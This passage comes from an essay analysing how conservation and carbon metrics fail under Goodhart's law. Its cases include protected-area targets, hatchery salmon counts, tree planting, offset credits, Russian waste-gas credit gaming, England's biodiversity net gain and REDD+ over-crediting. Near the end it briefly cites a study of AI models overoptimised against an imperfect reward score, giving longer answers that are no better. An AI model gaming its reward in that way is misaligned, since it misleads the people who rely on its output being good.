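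None of these failures requires an extreme number of species. On the heath, the owner raised the count in a way that did not help the specialists, so the failure is causal. In England, the count was a poor proxy for the goal of restoring woodland, and nobody was trying to raise it. The Ghanaian case is partly extremal, because the squares came from a landscape that mixed farms and forest, and the policy would create a landscape with very little forest. Selecting sites by richness could also produce an extremal failure. Fletcher and colleagues warn that surveys near the boundary between habitats pick up species that depend on the adjacent land, so a search for the longest species lists would probably select many boundary sites.

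Richness is still cheap to measure and easy to explain, and it works better when the count includes only species that matter to the goal. Counting only woodland bird species gave the right answer in England. Fletcher and colleagues would use total richness only as "the barest of starting points" and never report it alone. They want surveyors to record how many individuals of each species they find, since a population's decline gives warning before the species disappears. Surveyors often collect these numbers already but discard them because they consider them less accurate than a record of which species were present.

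## Changing the number without changing the outcome: causal failures

When the owner of the heath cut tracks across it, the species count rose because roadside plants moved in, but the heathland plants did not benefit. Before the tracks, a longer species list could well have been a sign of a healthier heath. Whether such a sign stays reliable depends on which part of the system the manager changes. Manheim and Garrabrant show the possibilities in three causal diagrams. They don't discuss conservation, so matching cases to the diagrams requires judgement.

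In one diagram, a single cause drives both the goal and the metric, and the manager acts on that cause. Logging and fire are such causes in the Amazon. If a government stopped both, carbon and the number of species would eventually rise, but carbon would no longer show which recovered forests had the most species. The policy would have worked, and harm would come only if the government kept using carbon to choose its next forests.

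In another diagram, the goal affects the metric through an intermediate step, and the manager acts on that step. When wild salmon thrive, many adults return upriver to breed, and a counter at a weir records them. If a hatchery releases young fish that later swim past the same counter, the count rises whatever the state of the wild population. The forester's nest boxes worked the same way.

In the remaining diagram, the manager changes the metric directly, like a teacher who alters students' grades. Similarly, a minister can immediately increase a country's protected area by relabelling a state forest as a nature reserve without changing what anyone may do there.

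Manheim and Garrabrant add in a footnote that the altered grades are a causal failure only if the teacher is the one using them to track learning. Unlike gaming, a causal failure doesn't need a second party. A manager can sincerely want the goal and know that the metric has tracked it for decades, but still be wrong about what a particular action will do.

### Hectares that nobody wanted to farm

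Land is cheap to protect when few people want it for anything else. A government that puts a reserve on good farmland has to pay the owners or face their anger, while a reserve on a cold plateau costs little and loses few votes. But because farmers don't want the plateau, it would probably stay wild without a reserve. A government that wants the most hectares for its money will therefore tend to protect land where protection makes the least difference.

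Suppose plateau land costs $50 per hectare, and 1% of it would be cleared over the next 20 years. For $5 million, a government can protect 100,000 hectares and prevent the clearing of 1,000, if the reserve works perfectly. In the valley, land costs $1,000 per hectare and 40% would be cleared, so the same money protects 5,000 hectares and prevents the clearing of 2,000. The valley reserve prevents twice as much clearing but adds only a twentieth as much to the national total of protected land.

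Cheap land can be the right choice, because the area saved per dollar is the chance of clearing divided by the price per hectare. If valley land cost $4,000 per hectare, $5 million would save only 500 hectares there, and the plateau would be the better buy.

Most countries' reserves look more like the plateau. In *High and Far*, Joppa and Pfaff (2009) divided 147 countries into one-kilometre squares and tested which land features predicted whether a square was protected.

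| Feature of the land | Countries where it made protection more likely | Countries where it made protection less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper slope | 107 | 25 |
| Greater distance from roads | 108 | 26 |
| Greater distance from cities | 107 | 33 |
| Higher elevation | 88 | 52 |
| More species in the surrounding ecoregion | 50 | 80 |

*The counts omit countries where the association was not statistically significant.*

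Among protected areas, those with the strictest rules tended to be on even higher and steeper ground. National wildlife refuges in the United States are among the exceptions. They tend to be on low, productive land because they were meant for breeding birds.

An area target can't have started this habit everywhere. Joppa and Pfaff used data from 2007, three years before governments adopted Aichi Target 11, which called for protecting 17% of land and 10% of the sea by 2020. But the habit continued. *Bias in protected-area location and its effects on long-term aspirations* compares reserves from before 2004 with more recent ones and finds that neither group was sited to target places with many threatened vertebrates. Both seem to have been sited to avoid conflict with farming.

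Barnes and colleagues argued in 2018 that the target rewarded governments for choosing large areas that cost little to protect, as Goodhart's law would lead us to expect. The target also asked for reserves that were well managed, well connected and representative of different ecosystems, but governments mostly acted on the percentages. At least 40% of countries had protected 17% of their land. Yet over the previous decade the network had become only slightly more representative, and no more so than if governments had placed reserves at random.

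Barnes and colleagues also warn that a larger network of reserves can leave wildlife worse off. If a government adds reserves without adding money, the same rangers have to cover more ground, and protection weakens in the old reserves too. A threshold also removes the pressure on a government to protect more land once it reaches 17%, however much unprotected land is still under threat.

A count of hectares omits any comparison with the counterfactual. *The mismeasure of conservation* (Pressey, Visconti and colleagues, 2021) defines a reserve's impact as the loss it avoids plus the recovery it promotes, relative to what would have happened without protection. By this definition, the 100,000 hectares of plateau count as 1,000. *Making parks make a difference* (Pressey, Visconti and Ferraro, 2015) points out that such evaluation is well established in medicine, education and development aid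 but rare in conservation.

Comparing reserves with the land around them can overstate how much protection reduces clearing. Joppa and Pfaff (2010) explain in *Global protected area impacts* that the difference in clearing would show the effect of protection if governments placed reserves at random. But reserves tend to be on steep land far from markets, where there would be less clearing anyway. The correlation between reserves and lower forest loss is real, so a minister may conclude in good faith that more reserves will mean less clearing, and the next reserve on a mountainside will appear to confirm it.

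Barnes and colleagues want governments to abandon area targets. For forest reserves, they suggest starting with estimates of avoided deforestation, ideally from comparisons with similar unprotected land.

There is a good case for keeping area targets in some form, since they have probably secured land that would otherwise have no protection. Visconti, Butchart and colleagues argue for targets based on outcomes in *Protected area targets post-2020* (2019), but they accept that the old target probably led countries to protect more, according to Mongabay's *Scientists urge overhaul of the world's parks to protect biodiversity* (2019). *A Review of Evidence for Area-Based Conservation Targets* (Woodley, Locke and colleagues, 2019) concluded that targets of 17% of land and 10% of ocean were too low to conserve biodiversity, and that percentages must be considered together with quality. The world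 had protected 17% of its land and 8.2% of its ocean by November 2022, according to Blue Marine Foundation's *Eight things you should know about 30 x 30* (2025), which treats 30% as the minimum.

The defenders can also argue that reserves are nearly permanent, so one that prevents nothing today may prevent a great deal after somebody builds a road nearby. This argument is strong for remote lowland forest and weak for slopes that nobody could ever farm. Barnes and colleagues worry that permanence will instead lock in a badly placed network. They also suggest requiring at least half of the protected area to exceed a minimum standard of management, which would suit both sides. That would discourage reserves that exist only on paper, but a government could still meet the requirement with well-managed reserves on mountains that face little threat.

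### Counting released salmon

Hatcheries raise young salmon and trout in captivity and release them into rivers. The releases usually increase the number of fish, according to SeafoodSource's *Hatchery fish releases adversely affect wild salmonid populations, research finds*, which covers a review of research published between 1970 and 2021. The total count is a reasonable metric if the manager's goal is more fish to catch, but it fails if the goal is a wild population that can sustain itself. For example, if the number of wild fish passing a weir drops from 10,000 to 6,000 while the number of hatchery fish grows from zero to 8,000, the total count rises from 10,000 to 14,000.

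In Manheim and Garrabrant's diagram, acting on the intermediate step need not affect the goal. Hatchery fish can harm it, because they compete and breed with wild fish. Trout Unlimited, an American conservation group, reports that over 80% of the studies in the review found adverse effects on wild populations and only 3% found a benefit. Nearly all the beneficial cases were intensive programmes to rescue badly depleted wild populations, where a few extra fish may matter more than their origin.

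These percentages count papers, so they don't show how large the harm is or how many rivers it affects. Researchers may also be more likely to study hatcheries where they already suspect a problem. John McMillan, who led the review, is science director of Trout Unlimited's campaign for wild steelhead trout. National Fisherman's *Global synthesis study reveals hatchery salmon adversely impact wild populations* notes that the review found no definitive proof that hatchery salmon cause wild populations to decline, although the weight of evidence suggests they do.

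The count would be misleading even if hatchery fish were harmless, because growing releases can hide a decline in wild fish that has some other cause. Managers can fix this by marking hatchery fish, usually by clipping a fin, and counting wild fish separately. The separate count would reveal a decline in wild fish but not whether the hatchery caused it.

### Trees planted and trees standing

A forest department can raise its count of planted trees within weeks, but the carbon stored depends on how many are still growing decades later. *Limited effects of tree planting on forest canopy cover and rural livelihoods* (Coleman, Schultz and colleagues, 2021) mapped 430 plantations on the land of 60 randomly chosen local governments in Kangra, a district of Himachal Pradesh in northern India. It used satellite images from six dates between 1991 and 2018 to estimate how much of each plantation had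 dense canopy, meaning that tree crowns covered more than 40% of the ground.

The plantations dated from 1965 to 2018, so most images showed some sites before planting and others long afterwards. Coleman and colleagues lined the sites up by planting date and compared canopy at each age, a method economists call an event study. They controlled for slope, elevation, size and distance to a road, and for anything that affected a whole local area in a given year.

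The researchers expected canopy growth to become visible within five to nine years. On average, they found no increase, and plantations over 20 years old had about as much dense canopy as newly planted ones. Broadleaf trees, which villagers prefer for firewood and animal feed, covered about 10% less of the 20-year-old plantations than of new ones. In a survey of 2,400 households, 42% used at least one plantation for firewood, feed or grazing, but only 9% of those users rated their dependence on plantations as medium or high.

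Planting could still have helped by stopping a decline. Coleman and colleagues reject this explanation because they would then expect canopy to fall before planting and hold up better afterwards, and it did not. The 40% threshold is a bigger concern because a site that thickened from 10% canopy to 35%, or from 50% to 80%, would show no change. The study could therefore have missed some growth, but it seems unlikely to have missed decades of widespread success. Kangra should also have been one of the easier places for planting to succeed, since it has fairly good local government and a long history of cooperation between villagers and foresters.

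Coleman and colleagues suggest that the foresters had little open land, so they planted most of the trees where others already grew. They also blame forest departments for focusing on planting targets rather than on helping trees keep growing. Pushpendra Rana, a forest officer who worked on the study, says in Mongabay India's *Why India's tree planting programmes are falling short* (2026) that about half of the state's planting money goes to places that already have trees or don't suit them.

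The number of trees planted and the number of hectares protected both measure actions that are supposed to lead to a conservation goal. A manager can increase either number directly, but whether doing so achieves the goal depends on factors the number omits, such as care for the saplings or threats to the land.

By measuring canopy, a government could learn whether planted trees survived, but not whether they were the right trees. Dhanapal G, an environmental researcher, told Mongabay India that most forest departments plant fast-growing commercial species, especially teak and eucalyptus, sometimes on grassland that should stay open. India counts any plot of more than one hectare with over 10% canopy as forest, so private plantations can raise the national forest total. Canopy is the intermediate step between native forest and the official figure, so planting eucalyptus can raise the figure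 without adding native forest.

Some planting does seem to increase tree cover. A study of eight Indian programmes compared spending between 2013 and 2019 with changes in tree cover outside forests between 2017 and 2023. Only the programme that directly promotes trees on farms had a strong positive association with tree cover. Farmers choose species they can use or sell, which gives them a reason to keep the trees alive. But states had to assess their own needs and apply for the money, so the programme may have attracted states where farmers were already keen to plant.

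### Real offsets that raise emissions

A count of planted trees can mislead a government about the plantation itself, but a carbon credit can be accurate about its project and still mislead a government about the atmosphere, because paying for the project changes prices elsewhere. *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* (Globus-Harris and Karney, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model of a whole economy, in which prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market.

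Businesses in the model make goods from energy and "capital", which stands for all other inputs. The energy comes from renewables and fossil fuels. The government puts a small tax on capital and uses the revenue to pay renewable producers an offset price for each unit of energy. Carbon accounts then assume that each extra unit of renewable energy replaces one unit of fossil energy:

credited cut = fossil emissions per unit × extra renewable energy

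The actual change in emissions has two parts:

actual change = fossil emissions per unit × change in fossil energy + emissions per unit of capital × change in capital used to make goods

The credits are accurate if fossil energy falls by exactly as much as renewable energy rises and nothing else changes. Prices make this unlikely. In the model, raising the offset price always increases renewable output, and in the cases where emissions rise, energy becomes cheaper compared with other inputs. Businesses that can easily switch towards energy then use more of it. If renewables are a poor substitute for fossil fuels, perhaps because gas plants must run after sunset, the extra energy includes more fossil fuel. Emissions from making goods fall slightly because the energy sector has drawn some capital away, but the increase from fossil fuels can be larger.

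The result depends mainly on two elasticities of substitution, which measure how much buyers change their mix of two inputs when relative prices change. At an elasticity of 3, a 1% change in relative price shifts the ratio of the inputs by 3%.

| Elasticity between renewables and fossil fuels | Elasticity between energy and other inputs | Change in fossil energy | Actual change in emissions per 100 tonnes credited |
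|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.31% | 94 tonnes less |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.16% | 54 tonnes less |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.01% | 21 tonnes less |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | +0.15% | 49 tonnes more |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | +0.30% | 90 tonnes more |

*Effects of a 10% rise in the offset price in an economy with roughly American proportions.*

In all five cases, none of the credited renewable energy would exist without the payments. An auditor who checked the projects one by one would find nothing wrong, and the buyer and seller could both be honest. The problem is similar to that of the windmills that changed the wind, because the payments change the prices on which the accounting implicitly depends. In the model, keeping the scheme small doesn't reduce the error per credit, which is the same for a small price rise as for a larger one, although the error would be harder to notice in national statistics.

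Globus-Harris and Karney chose the elasticities to illustrate a range of outcomes, so the table shows that emissions can rise, not that they usually do. The model also assumes that the economy has a fixed amount of capital, that good sites for renewables are limited while fossil fuel supply is not, and that the government buys all the offsets. Under a narrow set of other values, emissions rise even though fossil energy use falls, because businesses use more capital that causes emissions. Emissions in the model can also fall by more than the accounts show, either because renewables replace fossil fuels almost perfectly or because the payments lead existing wind farms to run more often without earning extra credits.

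Globus-Harris and Karney briefly apply the model to forests, with timber in place of fossil fuels and activities such as recreation in place of renewables. Because recreation is a poor substitute for timber, they expect forest offsets to earn too many credits or even to raise emissions. Too many credits seems plausible, because people who still want timber will get it from somewhere else. A rise in emissions is harder to believe without further evidence, because setting aside a forest for recreation usually takes land away from loggers, and the model has no such limit on timber.

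## People who respond to the metric: adversarial failures

An adversarial failure needs a second party with its own aims, whereas offset credits can mislead even when everyone involved is honest. Manheim and Garrabrant call this second party the agent and the party that uses the metric the regulator. They use Campbell's law to model agents who already want something the regulator doesn't and exploit a metric they know the regulator will use. Other agents have no interest in the metric until the regulator starts paying for it, which can lead to a cobra effect.

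### Two models of the agent

Suppose a government lets a power company open a plant only if the company funds a forest project credited with at least 12,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The government pays the company nothing. The company wants to spend as little as possible, as it would under any rule. The model of Campbell's law has two equations:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A × X

G_R is the regulator's goal, the tonnes a project actually keeps out of the air. M_R is the regulator's metric, the tonnes credited. X is the difference between them, which here comes from errors in the baseline. G_A is the agent's goal, the money the company saves by choosing a particular project. M_A is the score the company uses to choose, and multiplying by X means the company looks for projects that are both cheap and over-credited.

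| Project | Real saving (G_R) | Error (X) | Tonnes credited (M_R) | Money saved (G_A) | Company's score (M_A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | +5 | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| B | 10 | +5 | 15 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 10 | −5 | 5 | 3 | −15 |
| D | 10 | −5 | 5 | 1 | −5 |

*Tonnes are in thousands and money is in millions of dollars.*

Across all four projects, the company's score is unrelated to its savings, since the two cheap projects average zero and so do the two expensive ones. This holds only if X averages zero. But the government's threshold rules out C and D, and of the two left, the one with the higher score saves more money. The company's way of choosing therefore works only because the government has a threshold. The company funds A, and the government records 15,000 tonnes when it got 10,000.

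The cobra effect takes its name from a story, possibly untrue, about colonial India. British officials offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the money. The model is a single equation:

G_A (after) = G_A (before) + M_R

In a crediting scheme, G_A (before) might be a factory's profit from selling its goods. M_R is the value of the credits it earns, at their price, and G_A (after) is the sum of the two, which the factory now tries to maximise. The agent then finds and changes Y, a cause of the metric that the regulator overlooked or had seen at only one level. In the story, Y is the number of caged snakes.

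Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a non-causal cobra effect, in which the agent responds to the payment only through selection. The Californian owners who joined because their forests compared well with the regional average seem to fit this version.

The two models suggest different remedies. If the officials stop paying, nobody has a reason to breed snakes, but the power company will keep looking for cheap, over-credited projects as long as the threshold is in place.

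### Waste gas in Russia

The main carbon case here involves chemical plants, not forests or wildlife. It is useful because the plants reported how much waste gas they made in each period, so their response to each rule change is unusually easy to see.

Plants that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant, produce a waste gas called HFC-23. Under the accounting rules of the time, one tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Plants that make sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), a gas used in electrical equipment, lose some of it as waste, and one tonne of SF6 counted as 23,900 tonnes. Joint Implementation, a scheme under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, let industrialised countries earn credits from projects that cut emissions and sell those credits to one another. A plant that burned its waste gas instead of venting it could earn thousands of credits per tonne.

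Suppose a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and produces 200 tonnes of HFC-23 as waste, a rate of 2%. Burning that waste earns 2.34 million credits. If the manager lets the waste rate rise to 3%, the plant earns 3.51 million credits. At €10 per credit, the additional 100 tonnes of waste bring in €11.7 million. Destroying the gas costs less than €1 per credit at plants in a sister scheme, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*.

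*Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) examines three projects at four Russian plants. Two of the projects began with safeguards against making extra waste. In June 2011 they adopted new monitoring plans without the safeguards and applied them retroactively from January 2010. In the second quarter of 2011, output of both waste gases jumped to levels never before reached or forecast at the plants, and it stayed high. The third project never had safeguards, and its waste output also rose well above historical levels.

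Most of the increase came from more waste per tonne of product rather than from higher production. At the plant in Perm, waste SF6 rose from 2% of useful output before the plant could earn credits to 16.9% between 2008 and 2010, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. The SF6 project at Perm won approval only in 2011 or 2012 and backdated its credits to 2008, so some of the reported rise may not have happened.

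Kollmuss and colleagues put the excess at 28 to 33 million credits, or 66% to 79% of those issued for the periods without safeguards. The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'* reports Kollmuss as saying that researchers "can not prove the fraud" and can only point to the facts. But the timing is hard to explain any other way, because the waste rate (Y in the cobra model) had been fairly stable until it became worth money.

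The extra waste did the climate no direct harm if the plants burned it, but the credits did harm because each one let its buyer emit a tonne, as Yeo (2015) explains in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*. The Kyoto rules were meant to prevent this by making a country give up one of its own emission allowances for every credit it issued. But Russian industry had collapsed after the fall of the Soviet Union, leaving the country with so many spare allowances that it lost nothing by giving some up.

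Kollmuss and colleagues think the projects very probably caused real cuts, because a plant has no financial reason to burn these gases without credits or regulations. The problem was the number of credits issued.

Independent auditors checked the projects but did not stop this. The original documents accounted for legal limits on emissions and described some HFC-23 as already being burned before the projects began. The 2011 versions reversed both points, and a different auditing firm confirmed each version. The firm that confirmed the 2011 versions also missed reports in which a plant burned more HFC-23 than it had generated, or had negative leaks.

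Something similar had already happened under the Clean Development Mechanism, Kyoto's scheme for developing countries and the source of the safeguards that the Russian projects dropped. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* found that plants there made significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. At many plants, output exactly matched the amount eligible for credits, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Unchecked*. A limit on credits therefore restrains an agent but also gives it a target.

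The total damage in that scheme is less certain. According to Carbon Pulse, a study by Resources for the Future, an American research institute, found that some plants had raised production while the scheme was setting baselines and so received too many credits. Others received too few, and the two errors may have cancelled out. If so, the net harm to the atmosphere was small, although the plants that inflated their output still profited.

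### Scoring habitat in England

England's biodiversity net gain rule seems to create agents of both kinds, though matching them to the models is a matter of judgement. Since February 2024, most developers have had to increase biodiversity by at least 10%, as measured by a prescribed metric, and maintain the gain for at least 30 years. Developers are much like the power company, because they want to build houses and must pass the test to do so. Landowners who create habitat and sell the resulting units to developers are closer to the cobra breeders, because the rule gave them a reason to care about the metric.

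Miles, Duffus and colleagues, in *An influential biodiversity market may not direct investment toward habitats of national importance*, set out how the score works:

units = area × score for habitat type × score for condition

The score for type, officially called distinctiveness, reflects the conservation value of that kind of habitat. Condition is the habitat's ecological quality compared with the best it could be. A planned habitat loses 3.5% of its units for each year it will need to reach its target condition, and more if it is difficult to create.

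Suppose a developer wants to build on two hectares of grassland with a type score of 4 and a condition score of 2. The site has 16 units, so the developer must provide 17.6. If the assessor scores the condition as 1 instead, the site has 8 units and the developer must provide only 8.8. The developer then promises a hectare of new habitat with a type score of 4 and a condition score of 3, which would be worth 12 units if it existed today. If it needs ten years to mature, it counts for about 8.4, before any discount for difficulty. The developer therefore gains if the assessor gives the existing habitat a low condition score and the promised habitat a high one.

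Official guidance, *The Statutory Biodiversity Metric* (2024), requires a "competent person" to assess each habitat's condition at the best time of year for that habitat. But *Calculate biodiversity value with the statutory biodiversity metric* tells the developer or land manager to hire this person, and developers of small sites who use a simpler version of the metric don't have to hire anyone. Most ecologists are presumably honest, but an assessor who makes a borderline call works for a client whose costs depend on it and who decides whom to hire next time.

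Because the score compares a site before and after development, an owner could also gain by damaging the habitat before anyone surveys it. In the example, letting the condition score fall from 2 to 1 would halve the units required. The Environment Act 2021 therefore sets a cut-off date of 30 January 2020. If an owner has damaged the habitat since then without permission, the calculation uses its value before the damage. Damage before that date counts as part of the starting state. The rule removes most of the reward for clearing a site early, if the planning authority can find out what habitat was there before.

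Landowners can follow every rule and still produce the wrong habitats. Miles and colleagues calculated how the score would change if a hectare of cropland or poor grassland were converted to 46 other habitats in various conditions, 131 outcomes in all. Many conversions lost units. Grassland and scrub produced gains more often than woodland and wetland did, and on cropland the most distinctive habitats were more common among the conversions that lost units than among those that gained them. Without public data on prices and costs, Miles and colleagues could not say which conversions pay best, but a seller has little reason to create a habitat that reduces the score.

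The discounts for time and difficulty are useful because a developer who destroys a slow-growing habitat has to replace it with a larger area, which encourages developers to build elsewhere. But they also discourage farmers from creating that habitat.

The score may not track wildlife well even when nobody is exploiting it. *Five rules for scientifically-credible nature markets*, by zu Ermgassen, Swinfield and colleagues, reports that studies have found no correlation between the score and the number of invertebrate species or their abundance.

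### What developers deliver

Evidence about the habitats that developers have actually delivered is scarce. Developers make the vast majority of the gains on their own sites, and the records are spread over the websites of more than 200 planning authorities, without digital maps. Bristol Tree Forum's *Small sites, big losses* (2026) gathered 505 biodiversity gain plans from 59 authorities, but a plan records only what a developer promised. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues note that no biodiversity offset register in the world reports whether the promised gains were achieved. The 30-year promises are also less than three years old. In other schemes, most of the offsets that researchers have evaluated failed to prevent a net loss of biodiversity, although Wauchope and colleagues caution that the evidence is limited.

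England had a warning from the United States, where wetlands that developers restored themselves were consistently poor because standards were low and enforcement was weak. US regulators therefore moved in 2008 to hold these wetlands to the same standards as specialist wetland banks. England nevertheless set stricter standards for habitat that developers buy than for habitat they create on site. Private investment in the market for bought habitat has been far below the government's forecast, which zu Ermgassen and colleagues blame on this difference in standards.

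Many developers avoid the score altogether. About 86% of planning applications in the first year claimed an exemption, according to RSPB's *UK Government weakens biodiversity rules in favour of developers* (2026). More than half of all cases relied on a single exemption, which lets developers declare for themselves that their project has very little effect on habitat. The RSPB, a bird conservation charity that campaigns for a stronger rule, says this exemption is widely abused. The percentages alone can't prove that, because many small building jobs really do affect hardly any habitat. But developers save money by claiming the exemption, so their own declarations are weak evidence that they qualify.

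Since 6 August 2026, the government has also exempted developments on sites of up to 0.2 hectares. Bristol Tree Forum estimates that this removes about half of all development sites from the rule. In October the government announced another exemption, for housing on previously developed land of up to 1.5 hectares. Since 2 November, however, developers of major infrastructure projects have also had to provide the 10% gain, according to Defra's *Biodiversity net gain* (2026).

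The exemptions may reflect a government's decision that it wants homes more than habitat, which is not in itself a Goodhart effect. Eichler (2026), in *Biodiversity rule changes could unlock London homes, think tank says*, reports a claim that dropping the rule on previously developed land in London could allow hundreds of thousands of new homes. But size limits create new opportunities for gaming, because the developer of a site slightly larger than 0.2 hectares now has a reason to draw a tighter boundary or split the site in two.

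### Sellers, buyers and checkers

Someone who buys a faulty kettle will complain and shop elsewhere, but the buyer of a nature credit can't see whether it works. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues point out that when a credit already satisfies the law, the buyer often has little reason to find out. A cheap credit that does nothing then serves the buyer as well as an expensive one that saves a meadow.

Adverse selection, which helped inflate credits in California, also affects other nature markets. Projects that change nothing are cheap to supply because the owner gives up little, so they can undercut projects that do real work. Some carbon schemes also let sellers propose their own baselines, which matters a great deal in REDD+.

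Sellers of biodiversity credits may also be able to choose the target their site is scored against. Many schemes score each measurement as a percentage of the value expected in a pristine or recovered ecosystem, and Wauchope and colleagues warn that setting this target low makes small gains look large. Suppose restoration raises a site from 12 species to 15. The score rises from 40% to 50% against a target of 30 species, but from 60% to 75% against a target of 20. If a scheme issues one credit per hectare for each percentage point gained, the seller earns 15 credits per hectare with the lower target instead of 10, for the same three species. Nobody can be certain which target is right, because ecosystems change over time. A seller might also choose to measure whatever is likely to improve, even if it is a poor indicator of the site's health.

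The organisations meant to check credits can also have a stake in them. Some standards bodies in voluntary markets earn more when they issue more credits. Regulators are often short of money, and governments face pressure from buyers and sellers, who both benefit from looser rules. After lobbying, Australia relaxed its entry criteria for soil carbon credits in 2021. A surge in credits followed, and researchers later attributed most of the carbon gains to changes in rainfall. The country's regulator has also allowed projects for regrowing forest on cleared land to include land that was never cleared and already had many mature trees.

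### Can stricter rules fix this?

Independent assessment and stricter rules could probably prevent much of this gaming. The Russian plants produced far more waste after the safeguards were removed, which suggests that the safeguards had been working. Yeo reports that 97% of Germany's Joint Implementation credits rated highly for environmental integrity, while over 80% of those from Russia and Ukraine raised significant concerns. The countries had different kinds of projects, so oversight may not explain the whole gap, but Germany's results show that the scheme did not have to fail everywhere.

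The most helpful remedy would probably be to issue credits only after a project has achieved something, and to measure the result against similar land outside the project. Sellers would then have little to gain from optimistic forecasts. According to zu Ermgassen and colleagues, this is technically possible wherever satellites can measure the outcome, because researchers can now find comparison sites automatically and cheaply. They also want regulators to be able to fine sellers and take back credits, and outsiders to have the data to check projects and the right to go to court.

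This works much better for forest cover than for beetles, because satellites can't count most species. Wauchope and colleagues found that few biodiversity credit schemes use comparison sites. The schemes that use them measure those sites only once, so they would miss a recovery that happened both inside and outside the project.

Another proposal is to hold some credits back in a reserve. A scheme in which only 20% of the credited benefit is real would need to reserve four credits for every one it sells, zu Ermgassen and colleagues calculate. That would cover the shortfall on average, but requiring the same reserve from every seller would make it harder for honest sellers to compete. Someone who restores a wetland would have to do five times as much work per credit sold, while the owner of land that was never under threat could enrol five times as much of it at little cost.

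It also matters who hires the assessor. The Russian projects had outside auditors. England's ecologists need not otherwise work for the developer, but the developer still chooses and pays them. A planning authority could instead assign assessors and charge developers a fee. This would remove the incentive to please the client, though assessors could still make honest mistakes.

Some measurements are beyond sellers' control. Scientists can estimate global HFC-23 emissions from air samples and compare them with what countries report. UNEP's *SAP Report on HFC 23* puts the gap at 11,000 to 12,500 tonnes in 2023, down from a peak of 15,000. Unknown sources may account for some of the gap, so it doesn't prove that anybody reported falsely, but no plant can close it by rewriting its monitoring plan. Biodiversity has no equivalent of the shared atmosphere, so it has to be checked site by site.

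Strict rules also have to stay in place. The Russian projects dropped their safeguards when similar abuses in the Clean Development Mechanism were already in the news and their own government was in charge of oversight. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues conclude that regulators cannot be the whole solution, and they see outside scrutiny as a way to resist pressure for weaker rules.

Wauchope and colleagues doubt that voluntary biodiversity markets will get the enforcement they need, since even national schemes rarely have it. They propose that companies be allowed to buy credits as a contribution to nature but not to cancel out damage. An inflated credit would then waste the buyer's money without allowing any harm. This solution can't work for England's rule, because the rule's purpose is to make up for the habitat that developers destroy.

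## Telling the mechanisms apart in two forest carbon schemes

The right remedy depends on the mechanism, but Manheim and Garrabrant define the four mechanisms without saying how to identify them in a real case. Four questions follow fairly directly from their definitions, although matching the answers to mechanisms takes judgement.

| Question | What a yes points to | Simple case |
|---|---|---|
| Would enrolling sites at random remove the error? | Regressional failure | If the county drew ponds by lot, their counts would be right on average |
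| Does the proxy still track the goal inside its original range? | Extremal failure, if the proxy fails outside that range | In meadows, more flowers still mean more kinds of bee |
| Does the action move the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal? | Causal failure | Nest boxes raise the owl count without adding old trees |
| Would the error vanish if nobody gained from it? | Adversarial failure | Without payments, no farmer would set out potted orchids |

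The answer to several of these questions can be yes for the same case. This is true of California's offsets, because owners knew which forests the regional averages made look better than they were. The lottery question also needs care, since random enrolment removes only errors that average out. If every pond count were 20% too high, the county would still get less than it expected from ponds chosen at random.

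A graph of scores against outcomes can't replace these questions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI models optimised against an imperfect score, gives the example of answer length. If longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers are usually longer, selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. That failure is causal, but in the study's data it would look much like a regressional one.

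### How REDD+ projects set their baselines

In the first generation of REDD+ projects, the developer picked a "reference area" outside the project and measured how fast it had lost forest. The developer then used a model to forecast how much forest the project would lose without protection, and this forecast became the project's baseline.

Developers could choose among several approved methods. Two of the four main ones required the reference area to face pressures within 10% of the range found in the project. The third allowed 20%, and the fourth had no similarity requirement. Depending on the method, the forecast could use a past average, a straight line, a curve or a simulation.

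*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six independent evaluations of 44 such projects. Each evaluation compared what had happened in project forests with what had happened in unprotected forests that were similar beforehand. By these estimates, 36 of the projects slowed deforestation, but the 44 projects together claimed to have saved 10.7 times as much forest as the evaluations support (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5).

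A few projects account for most of the excess. Without the nine largest issuers, the ratio falls to about 4.0. Noise alone would produce some of that drop, because the projects with the largest claims tend to have the most overestimated baselines. But errors equally likely in either direction would have roughly cancelled in the total, and only three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, claimed less than the evaluations found.

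### Where the excess came from

Swinfield and colleagues had enough data on 17 projects to break down the gap between the independent and certified figures. They started with the independent estimate of avoided deforestation and replaced its components one at a time with the projects' own.

| Estimate of avoided deforestation | Median (% of forest a year) | Change | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
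| Independent evaluation | 0.18 | | |
| With the project's own figure for clearing inside its boundary | 0.20 | +0.02 | about 2% |
| With the project's reference area as the comparison | 0.64 | +0.44 | 57% |
| With clearing in the reference area scaled to match the projects' own maps | 0.35 | −0.29 | −38% |
| Certified figure, which adds the forecasting model | 0.95 | +0.60 | about 78% |

The shares for reference areas and modelling add up to 135% because one of the other steps is negative. Project documents did not report clearing in the reference areas, so the researchers inferred what the projects' own maps would have shown there. Inside the projects, those maps typically showed 58% as much clearing as the independent map. Applying that ratio to the reference areas lowers the estimate of clearing there and increases the share of the gap attributed to modelling. Without the adjustment,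 modelling would account for 0.31 points, or 40% of the gap.

Swinfield and colleagues say the allocation is considerably uncertain. With only 17 projects, most of the steps are not statistically significant. Forest in the reference areas disappeared about 1.7 times as fast as in the independent comparison areas, but even that difference could be due to chance. There is good evidence that reference areas and models both inflated the baselines, but much weaker evidence about which inflated them more.

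### Applying the questions to REDD+

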